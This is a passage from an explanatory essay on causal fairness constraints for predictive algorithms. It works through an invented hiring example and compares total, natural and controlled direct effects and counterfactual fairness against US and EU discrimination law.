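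Lima and colleagues found that people of all political leanings and identities approved of equal treatment and condemned an algorithm that favoured the privileged, but disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals approved of this as much as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, the same split appeared between racial minorities and the dominant racial group. The researchers traced part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that the system was unjust made no difference to their opinions of the algorithms, which is also evidence that better information may not settle such disputes.

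### Putting the question to a group

The survey evidence suggests asking about facts and fairness separately, and asking about the whole path instead of the input. For the invented hiring score, the employer could tell a panel that 80% of the men and 40% of the women hold the certificate, and that this accounts for 0.20 of the 0.38 gap in average scores. Panel members would then answer three questions on their own before discussing them. Suppose the panel has ten men and ten women, and they answer as follows (these figures are also invented):

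| Question | Men answering yes | Women answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the certificate help people do this job well? | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Does a person's sex influence whether they get one? | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| If it does, is it fair for men to score higher on average for that reason? | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The "if" in the third question lets people who doubt the causal arrow still give a moral verdict. The employer should repeat the questions for every mediator and also ask about the direct path, since Lima and colleagues found that people disagree about direct effects that favour the disadvantaged. It can also ask how large an effect the panel would tolerate. In *I think this is fair*, a threshold of 0% meant that the participant would accept no unfairness. An answer above zero could supply the bound t in the constraint.

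Panel members should give a reason for each answer, and the employer should record objections as carefully as the majority view. *Causal Humility* (2026) describes a "Causal Card" that could serve as a model for part of this record. The card lists the decision at stake, the rival diagrams, their assumptions and the findings that differ between them. The paper's worked example uses census data on income and three algorithms that infer diagrams from data. One algorithm produced several paths from sex to salary, but no path from any protected attribute was fully directed in all three diagrams. The employer could add the panel's verdicts and objections to such a card.

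Before the answers come in, the employer should write down the rule it will use to classify each path. One reasonable rule is to call a path acceptable if most people in each group accept it, unacceptable if most people in each group reject it, and contested otherwise. The employer can then apply Nabi and Benkeser's rule to these classifications to choose between a total, direct or path-specific effect.

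Finding out which influences a community accepts takes time. Participants in *I think this is fair* spent an average of 20 minutes choosing and ranking features and 55 minutes on measures and thresholds. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* also describes the work as long and demanding, but feasible if people have the right information and tools.

### When injustice shaped the mediator

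Suppose the training college had turned women away. The panel might still agree that the certificate matters for the job. Binkyte and colleagues hold that one explaining variable makes a whole path acceptable, however many mediators lie on it, and Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of a resolving variable has the same consequence. Once someone labels the certificate as explaining, the effect of the college's discrimination also counts as acceptable under this rule.

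The employer can reply that it didn't run the college and needs people who can do the work. But a score that uses the certificate disadvantages women a second time because of the college's decision. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar choice over socioeconomic status in a blood-pressure trial. It treats socioeconomic status as non-allowable because Black participants' lower status is a main cause of the barriers they face, such as living in areas with fewer pharmacies. Adjusting for it would hide part of the disparity that the trial was meant to reduce.

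Jackson's earlier question about whether anyone can respond to a difference helps the panel judge a path. An employer that could teach the missing skill in two weeks has a weaker case for accepting the path than one hiring for work that is dangerous without years of training. Either way, the panel needs to know how the gap arose before it votes. The 94% who accepted criminal history might have answered differently if they had been told that police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

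### When the group is split

Discussion won't settle every disagreement. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* treats the choice of allowable covariates as a value judgement and reports its results under two sets of them. The employer can do the same, reporting the gap as 0.38 if the certificate path is unacceptable and 0.18 if it is acceptable, and fitting a predictor under each judgement. Someone still has to choose between them, but everyone can see what the disagreement is about and how much it changes the results.

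Requiring the total effect to be zero does not satisfy both camps, even though the total effect covers every path. If a predictor has no total effect but still rewards the certificate, it has to score some men lower than women with the same certificate status. People who think the certificate path is fair will see that as direct discrimination against men.

A simple majority is a poor way to settle disagreement about a path because it can hide opposition concentrated in one group. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' census-matched sample, 12% of respondents were African American. If all of them had rejected a path and everyone else had accepted it, approval would have been 88%. In the invented panel, 13 of the 20 members accept the certificate path, but 6 of the 10 women, whose scores it lowers, reject it.

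Counting the groups separately shows this but can't settle the matter, because men could equally object to a remedy that lowers their scores. There is a good case for giving more weight to the people a path disadvantages, since they are asked to tolerate an inequality while the others are asked to give up an advantage. The employer might still decide against the women on the panel, for instance because uncertified work is unsafe. It should then publish their objections alongside its reasons, and it must still comply with discrimination law, which may forbid a path that most of the panel accepts.

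## What discrimination law allows and requires

US discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* pairs disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with indirect ones. This pairing is a useful start, but using a predictor with no average direct effect can still be illegal.

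### Disparate impact and business necessity

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). As de Kervor and Levine recount, Black employees challenged a high school diploma requirement and aptitude tests that kept many of them out of better-paid jobs, although nobody had proved that the employer chose the tests to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991.

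A claimant under Title VII must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, a requirement that employees lift 100 pounds may exclude more women than men, and is illegal unless business necessity justifies it (Parsons Behle, 2026).

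In the invented hiring example, the employer would have to defend its use of the certificate by showing that it matters for the job. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* represents this defence, called business necessity, by marking each causal path as either covered by it or not.

### The European counterparts

Under EU directives, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can objectively justify such a criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim.

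The law permits direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a genuine occupational requirement. Age is the main exception, because member states may allow justified differences in treatment by age.

### Where the causal match fails

Disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent, while a direct effect does not. If a résumé-scoring model favours men through first names that are missing from the auditor's data, the auditor would measure a direct effect, but a US court might find no intent. Conversely, if a lender picks a neutral criterion because it stands in for race, the effect is indirect but the lender's conduct is disparate treatment. Motive matters less in EU law. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability doesn't depend on fault.

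Disparate impact also covers more than mediated effects. A claimant has to show that the practice causes the group's disadvantage, but not that the attribute caused members of the group to have the relevant characteristic. Even if the gap in certificates arose only because the employer recruited men and women from different places, relying on certificates would still disadvantage the women in the pool. The UK Supreme Court took this approach to indirect discrimination in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where it held that minority and older candidates, who failed a civil service test more often, did not need to explain why.

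A list of acceptable paths doesn't show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose a one-hour practical test predicted supervisors' ratings as well as the certificate does and produced a smaller gap between men and women. The certificate would still be relevant to the job, but an employer who refused to switch could lose under Title VII. A panel that had accepted the certificate path before anyone thought of the practical test would have to reconsider.

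The burden of proof also matters because it determines who loses when the causal evidence is unclear. Under the EU directives, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent has to prove that there was none. Getting those facts can be difficult. Binkyte and colleagues describe a New Jersey case in which experts estimated that reverse engineering DNA-matching software would take up to eight and a half years. An employer with access to its own scoring function can test it in minutes by changing the sex on each file.

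The law also protects individuals, while the constraints here concern averages. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine has discriminated against both. The Court applied a similar principle to disparate impact in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that an employer whose written test excluded a larger share of Black candidates could not defend the test by citing Black candidates' success in the final promotions.

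### Four versions of the hiring score

These cases are a problem for a predictor that uses sex to meet an average constraint. The table shows the original scores, the most accurate scores with no natural direct effect, the most accurate with no total effect, and scores from a method that uses sex only to fit the model. Women are the reference group.

| Applicant | No constraint | No natural direct effect | No total effect | Sex in fitting only |
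|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no certificate | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Woman, certificate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Man, no certificate | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Man, certificate | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

When the natural direct effect is zero, women with a certificate score 0.56 and men with a certificate score 0.77. Among applicants without a certificate, women score 0.26 and men score 0.12. These differences cancel when averaged over women's certificate rates, but a woman with a certificate and a man without one could each say they would have scored higher if the file had recorded the other sex.

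Removing the total effect adds 0.19 to every woman's score and subtracts 0.19 from every man's. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated the hiring score as the result of such a test, this adjustment would be hard to defend.

The last column is the average of the man's and the woman's original scores for each certificate status. The developer needs past applicants' sex to fit the model, but a new applicant's sex does not affect the score. Men still score 0.16 higher on average because more of them hold the certificate. A model fitted without sex gives a slightly larger gap, 0.19, because the certificate partly stands in for sex.

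### Whether correcting with the attribute is itself discrimination

The legal argument against using the protected attribute in scoring starts with *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination even though the statistics were right, because many women do not live longer than the average man. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court held that an explicitly sex-based policy is disparate treatment whether or not the employer meant any harm.

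In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. An employer that changed applicants' scores after seeing a racial gap would face a similar objection.

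Defenders of race-aware design also rely on *Ricci*, because the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many ways of removing bias from a model are not racial preferences, because nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model that the employer has not yet used.

Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the law leaves some room for a model to use race to decide how much weight to give other traits. A court might resist this because, in the hiring score, giving the certificate its most accurate weight for each sex means it raises a woman's score less than a man's, which gives her an obvious complaint.

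Another defence treats the correction as affirmative action. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent concludes that existing doctrine leaves room for it. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) allowed some voluntary plans to correct clear workforce imbalances. But neither case approved a formula that adds a fixed amount to everyone in one group, and the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

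Using the attribute only to fit the predictor is easier to defend, because two applicants whose files differ only in that attribute get the same score. The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023) offers some support. The court upheld a selective public high school's admissions rules that ignored applicants' race but were adopted partly to increase diversity.

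The developer's reason for using the attribute during fitting also matters. One use is to estimate how much the certificate contributes, so that the certificate doesn't stand in for sex. Another is to search for weights that produce a chosen gap between men and women. A critic could say that in the second use the employer picked the weights because of their effect on each sex, which is close to what *Ricci* condemned. No US appellate court appears to have ruled on either use in a machine-learning model.

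*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) raises another objection to using the protected attribute only in fitting. A model that is fitted to narrow a gap between men and women, but cannot use sex at scoring, may give higher scores for irrelevant traits that are more common among women, such as long hair. Women without those traits then lose out. The law may therefore favour a form of correction that is less fair to some of the people it is meant to help.

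### Test-Achats and sex in insurance prices

The nearest European ruling is *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 EU directive on goods and services prohibited insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits for individuals, but it let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumers' association challenged this exception. The Court of Justice struck it down from 21 December 2012 because the exception had no time limit and so could permanently defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment.

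*Test-Achats* rules out a direct effect of sex on an individual's price, even when sex predicts claims accurately, but it doesn't require insurers to charge men and women the same on average. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, for example, an insurer could still charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even if men drive more of these cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. The guidelines also let insurers collect sex data and use it internally, such as to estimate total risk, as long as individual premiums did not differ by sex. The "sex in fitting only" column works in much the same way.

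Outside insurance, the best defence for using the attribute in scoring is positive action, which EU law allows within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to assess each candidate objectively and could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. A score that automatically adds 0.19 for every woman looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

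### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Even a method that uses the protected attribute only during fitting needs data on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Recruitment and credit-scoring systems are generally high-risk.

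The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These conditions suit fitting and checking a model much better than scoring applicants, which would need each new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system runs. The provision also creates no exception to the discrimination directives.

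Sex is not a special category of personal data, so the employer in the example would not need Article 10(5) to record it, although ordinary data-protection rules would still apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that deploy them, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A developer should check which version of the text is in force.

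### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under the order, all agencies must give low priority to enforcing it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect depends on what agencies and courts do.

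In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which cover recipients of its funding. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). As of August 2026, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) had only proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules. Removing them would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

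The biggest completed change for private companies is in credit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the credit discrimination statute does not cover disparate impact. The Bureau reasoned that the statute does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. Neutral criteria are still illegal if a lender designs or applies them as intentional proxies for protected attributes. In most cases, the Bureau also regards it as disparate treatment to consider a protected attribute when evaluating an application. Age is an exception, since lenders may use it in a statistically sound scoring system, but not to mark down elderly applicants.

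Lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics to test their models. The Bureau declined to add this to the rule, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the Bureau has no authority over other laws.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit against it is pending. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, briefing is scheduled to run until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

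In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded on 9 June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been interpreting Title VII's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutionally. Ogletree Deakins reports that the Office considers selection procedures such as aptitude tests presumptively job-related and thinks claimants should have to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII.

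The EEOC has also planned to rescind its Uniform Guidelines, which set out how employers can justify a selection procedure with unequal results. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to Ogletree Deakins. On 30 June the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*.

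Many of these agencies argue that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to consider race to avoid unequal results. HUD says this encourages unconstitutional racial balancing. The same argument could be used against a predictor whose developer uses race to equalise average scores, even if the developer sees this as removing bias.

Some states are moving the other way. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have acted to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions. According to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they will keep enforcing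 civil rights protections. The National Association of Realtors notes that the 2025 order directs the US Attorney General to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws. This conflict may therefore end up in court.

### What a designer can conclude

A US employer takes the least legal risk if changing only the sex on a file never changes the score. This makes the direct effect zero at every value of the mediators, which is stricter than setting the average natural direct effect to zero and closer to the test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, where everything except the attribute stays the same. The employer should then check whether the certificate is necessary for the job and whether another requirement would produce a smaller gap. If it wants to reduce the total effect, replacing the certificate or offering training is much safer than adjusting scores by sex.

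A US lender has a similar reason to keep race and sex out of scoring. Federal credit law, as the CFPB now reads it, doesn't require the lender to limit a mediated effect unless the mediator is an intentional proxy for a protected attribute. State law may still require a limit, and the Fair Housing Act may too for mortgages, so a lender that operates nationally can't ignore mediated effects.

In the EU, a designer should normally remove any direct effect for each individual and be ready to justify each mediator that disadvantages a group. If a mediator has no objective justification, the designer has reason to constrain the total effect or a path-specific effect, preferably by changing the inputs or how the model is fitted. The Court of Justice has not decided whether using the attribute to fit a model to a target gap is itself direct discrimination. In the US, it is unclear whether courts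 will accept the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII and whether the CFPB's rule will survive.

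## When to constrain the total effect

The law narrows the choice of effect but rarely determines it. If a community concludes that the attribute should not affect anyone's score by any route, whether through the entry on the form or a certificate earned years earlier, the total effect is the one to constrain, because it includes every route.

On the real outcome, the total effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between people's outcomes with S=1 and with S=0. The prediction has a total effect of its own:

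Θ(ψ) = E[ψ(1, M(1), X)] − E[ψ(0, M(0), X)].

The mediators change with the attribute, while the background variables X stay fixed. In the invented hiring example, where sex means sex as lived since birth, 80% of applicants would hold the certificate as men and 40% as women. Their average would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70 as men and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 as women, so the total effect is 0.38 for both the unconstrained score and the real outcome.

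An easy mistake in calculating the total effect is to switch the sex column and rerun the predictor with everyone's certificate unchanged. This gives 0.22, which leaves out much of the effect that sex has through the certificate.

Nabi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the predictor only the attribute and background variables, so the formula becomes the average of ψ(1, X) − ψ(0, X). This average still includes the mediated path, because the attribute acts as a proxy for the missing mediator. In their simulation, the attribute lowers the outcome by 1 directly and by about 0.27 through a mediator that is not an input, and the unconstrained predictor has a total effect of about −1.27. If the mediators are inputs, Nabi and Benkeser's general formula gives the version above when every path counts as impermissible.

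The total effect also doesn't depend on which mediators someone has listed or how detailed the data on them are. People who disagree about whether a first name is a mediator can still agree on the total effect.

### A case for and a case against

If people consider even one path fair, such as one through qualifications or official records, removing the total effect will also offset that path's influence.

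*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) describes a case where it is plausible to reject every path from race to the prediction. A city wants to estimate crime rates by neighbourhood to allocate police. Its analyst combines a register of residents' race and addresses with arrest records. Segregated housing influenced where people of each race live, and neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests. A resident with no arrest record may never have been caught. Few people would defend segregation or uneven policing as a reason to predict more crime, and a predictor that reproduced their effects would send more police to the places that already have the most.

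The argument depends on race affecting arrests only in these ways. Suppose segregation also left some neighbourhoods poorer, and poverty led to more burglaries. Residents whose homes were burgled would want the city to know, but a predictor with no total effect of race could hide part of the problem. The case for the constraint is strongest when the records mostly reflect how officials treated people.

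Graduate admissions at Berkeley are a case against constraining the total effect. Kusner and colleagues see the choice of course as the applicant's own, so they judge women's lower admission rate acceptable if it arises only because more women apply to competitive courses. In Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the example, where the university ignores sex, the most accurate predictor of its decisions that has no total effect of sex would add 7 percentage points to every woman's predicted chance of admission and subtract 7 from every man's. In the arts and humanities, which admit 10% of applicants of either sex, women would then have a predicted admission rate of 17% and men 3%.

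Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the choice of department is part of what sex means. Someone who agrees might still prefer changing who applies to science to lowering the scores of men who apply to study history.

### When dropping the attribute is enough

If the only other inputs are background variables, dropping the attribute removes the total effect. An employer whose files list only sex and age could fit a score on age alone. Switching an applicant's sex would not change her age, so it would not change her score. A predictor that keeps sex as an input may meet the same constraint with less error, but dropping sex is simpler.

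This fails if a mediator remains. When the hiring score is fitted without sex, it is 0.70 for applicants with a certificate and 0.225 for those without. Multiplying this difference of 0.475 by the 40-point gap in certificate rates gives the gap of 0.19 noted earlier, which is half the original total effect.

Dropping the protected attribute from a predictor can even give the attribute an effect on the prediction that it doesn't have on the real outcome. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from whether people drive red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so race has no effect on accidents. An insurer that uses car colour but not race therefore charges that group more.

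An invented example shows why adding race as an input helps. Let a driver's preference for red, R, equal race, S (0 or 1, in equal shares), plus aggressiveness, which is independent of race and has a variance of 1. Let the accident rate equal aggressiveness. Apart from a constant, the best linear prediction from R alone is 0.8R, so race has a total effect of 0.8 on it. With race as a second input, the best prediction is R − S, which equals aggressiveness, so the total effect is zero. Kusner and colleagues show that adding race no longer removes the total effect if race or car colour also influences the outcome, as the certificate may in hiring.

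### Gaps that come from background variables

Plečko and Bareinboim split the gap between two groups' averages into the total effect and a part that comes from background variables. A constraint on the total effect does not limit the second part. Suppose 70% of the men and 40% of the women in another pool are over 40. A score based only on age gives 0.6 to people over 40 and 0.4 to everyone else, so men average 0.54 and women 0.48. The total effect of sex is zero, but the gap is 0.06, and disparate impact law may still apply to it.

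A constraint on the total effect can also miss the use of a variable that helps determine the attribute. An applicant's race doesn't cause her mother's race, so a predictor could use her mother's race and still show no total effect of her own race. Kusner and colleagues respond that if race is protected, the mother's race should be too.

### Opposite effects that cancel

A total effect of zero can also conceal two large effects. Imagine a second employer whose female applicants are the ones more likely to hold the certificate. These figures are invented too:

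| Applicant | Share of own sex | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, no certificate | 20% | 0.2 |
| Woman, certificate | 80% | 0.7 |
| Man, no certificate | 60% | 0.4 |
| Man, certificate | 40% | 0.9 |

Both sexes average 0.60 because the direct effect of being a man (+0.2) cancels the effect through the certificate (−0.2). This employer therefore passes a test of the total effect without changing anything, even though every woman scores 0.2 less than a man with the same certificate status. The six résumé-scoring cases that Yu and colleagues found follow this pattern.

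The balance can also be lost without any change to the scoring function. If the share of men with a certificate rose to 60%, men would average 0.70 and the total effect would be 0.10. Pearl makes a similar point about a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's direct effect is a stable biological relationship, but its total effect varies with how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant.

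### Individuals and counterfactual fairness

Effects can also cancel between people. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up where being a man raises a younger applicant's chance of being hired by 20 percentage points and lowers an older applicant's by 20. Half the applicants are in each age group, and sex does not influence education, the only other factor in hiring, so the total effect is zero.

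Optimising under the constraint can produce this pattern where none existed. In a worked example from Nabi and Benkeser, a background variable runs from −2 to 2 and the attribute adds 0.75 to everyone's unconstrained prediction. Under their formula for the most accurate predictor with no total effect, the attribute still adds about 0.22 for people in the middle of the range but subtracts about 0.52 for people at either end.

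Kusner and colleagues object to average constraints for this reason. Their own criterion, counterfactual fairness, applies to each person. Write ψ(s) for the prediction a person would get if S were s, with the mediators changing too. For every possible file and every score y, the criterion requires

P(ψ(1) = y | S, M, X) = P(ψ(0) = y | S, M, X).

To check it, the analyst uses the person's file to estimate the unobserved factors that shaped it, such as talent, then changes the attribute in the causal model, and finally works out what the rest of the file and the prediction would have been.

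In the hiring example this is far stricter than a zero total effect, which lets the score vary with the certificate. Assume that anyone who would hold a certificate as a woman would also hold one as a man. Then 40% of applicants would hold one as either sex, 40% only as men, and 20% as neither. A woman without a certificate could belong to either of the last two groups, so her score must equal that of a man with a certificate and also that of a man without one. A woman with a certificate would also hold one as a man, so her score must equal that of a man with a certificate. If sex and the certificate are the only inputs, everyone must therefore get the same score, and the most accurate choice is 0.51.

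More information about each person gives a predictor more to use under this constraint. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 US law students. They believed that race and sex influenced both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, which left no background variables to use, so they predicted from an estimate of each student's knowledge, which they modelled as a hidden variable. The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all inputs, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.929 with estimated knowledge. An alternative method had an error of 0.918, using the part of each score that race and sex did not explain.

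The loss of accuracy is modest, but the fairness claim depends on the model of knowledge being right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. An average effect needs weaker assumptions. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes an intermediate measure, the probability that a prediction would change if the attribute were set to its reference value. Effects in opposite directions cannot cancel in this measure, but estimating it still requires a model of what would have happened to each case.

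Like a constraint on the total effect, counterfactual fairness treats every path from the protected attribute as unfair. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, call this restrictive because it includes paths such as gender's influence on income through education. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) uses a hypothetical case to argue that an algorithm can be fair without satisfying counterfactual fairness.

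### Different scores for the same certificate

The main objection to constraining the total effect is that people with the same qualifications get different predictions. In the hiring example, the most accurate predictor with no total effect scores women above men by 0.08 among people with a certificate and by 0.28 among people without one. Men still gain 0.20 on average through the certificate, and the predictor offsets this with a natural direct effect of −0.20. It therefore uses both the direct path and the path through the certificate, even if the employer chose the constraint because it objected to both.

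The men without certificates have the strongest complaint, because they score 0.11 even though supervisors rate 30% of them well. The correction is meant to offset men's better chance of earning a certificate, but these men did not earn one.

Defenders of this constraint reply that the qualifications themselves reflect past injustice. Hellman (2024) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that past injustice creates real differences in skills, health and wealth, so a decision based on perfectly accurate data can still compound it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* reports Hellman's example of a woman who is refused a loan because she has a low income, which is low because employers pay women less. Better data would not help her, because the lender has already measured her income correctly.

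On this view, identical certificates can represent different achievements. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019) interprets counterfactual fairness as a form of affirmative action, in which a woman with a high test score might have scored even higher as a man. If the training college turned most women away, the women it admitted may well have been stronger candidates than the men it admitted.

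This reply is persuasive about the woman and the loan, but it doesn't justify a flat adjustment. The predictor adds 0.19 to every woman's score, whether or not the college disadvantaged her. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism of equal opportunity, a group criterion that requires equal admission rates among qualified men and women. A university could satisfy this criterion by favouring qualified women who had faced fewer barriers over qualified women who had faced more.

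Hellman's argument therefore supports an adjustment based on what each person lost, which is closer to counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) considers the simpler compromise of accepting disadvantaged candidates who fall just short of the threshold for privileged groups. It warns that the size of this allowance would be hard to set and open to dispute, whereas a causal model at least offers a principled way to calculate it.

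Hellman also claims only that we have a reason to avoid compounding injustice, and other reasons can outweigh it. One is the interest of the person whose score goes up. A job offer usually benefits the applicant even if her score was too high, but a borrower whose predicted chance of repayment is too high may get a loan she can't repay. Kusner and colleagues hope that fairer lending would increase the share of women's businesses that succeed over time, though they admit that nobody can predict this precisely. Until that happens, a lender persuaded by Hellman might do more good by keeping the accurate estimate and offering easier terms.

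## Choosing between a controlled and a natural direct effect

A constraint on the total effect offsets every influence of the attribute, including influences that people accept. If a community decides that the attribute may act only through an agreed list of mediators, the developer should constrain a direct effect instead. In the invented hiring example, people with this view don't mind that men score higher on average because more of them have the certificate. They object that a man with the certificate scores 0.8 while a woman with it scores 0.5.

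Influence through a mediator that is not on the list counts as direct, as in the résumé study by Yu and colleagues. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) also warn of this in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, and set three conditions for the list. A listed variable must not come before the attribute, must not measure a discriminatory trait, and must be relevant to the task. They would normally accept income but not blood pressure for a lender whose protected attribute is race.

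### Two ways to hold the mediators still

The controlled direct effect at a mediator value m is

E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

To compute a controlled direct effect, we set the mediator to the same value m for everyone and change only the attribute. There is one such effect for each value of m. In the hiring example, the effect is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 without the certificate and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with it.

The natural direct effect is

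E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

Here each person keeps the mediator value they would have under S=0, so some people have the certificate and others don't. To constrain a predictor, the developer replaces the outcome Y with the prediction ψ in either formula. For the unconstrained hiring score, both versions give the same numbers.

The table shows the average score for each combination of sex and certificate rate:

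| Everyone scored as | Certificates at women's rate (40%) | Certificates at men's rate (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.70 |

For example, scoring everyone as men while 40% hold the certificate gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. The natural direct effect is the difference between the two numbers in a column. Counted as an advantage to men, it is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 when women are the reference group and 0.70 − 0.44 = 0.26 when men are.

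Pearl shows that in a simple model like this one, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled effects, each weighted by the share of the reference group at that mediator value. With men as the reference group, the effect is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. For the real outcome, the general formula also requires a "cross-world" assumption about combinations of sex and certificate that nobody can observe together.

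Many authors write "direct effect" without saying whether they mean the controlled or the natural one. Nabi and Benkeser mean the natural direct effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also uses the natural effect, measuring the direct effect of race on recidivism scores while keeping each defendant's prior record as it would be under a baseline race. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* splits a classifier's total effect into natural direct and indirect effects.

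*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the controlled direct effect. Under its definition, an AI system intends to avoid direct discrimination only if changing the attribute, with everything else fixed, does not change expected utility in any context. Readers told that a model has "no direct effect" of race should therefore check whether the formula holds the mediator at a fixed m or at M(0).

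### Splitting the total effect

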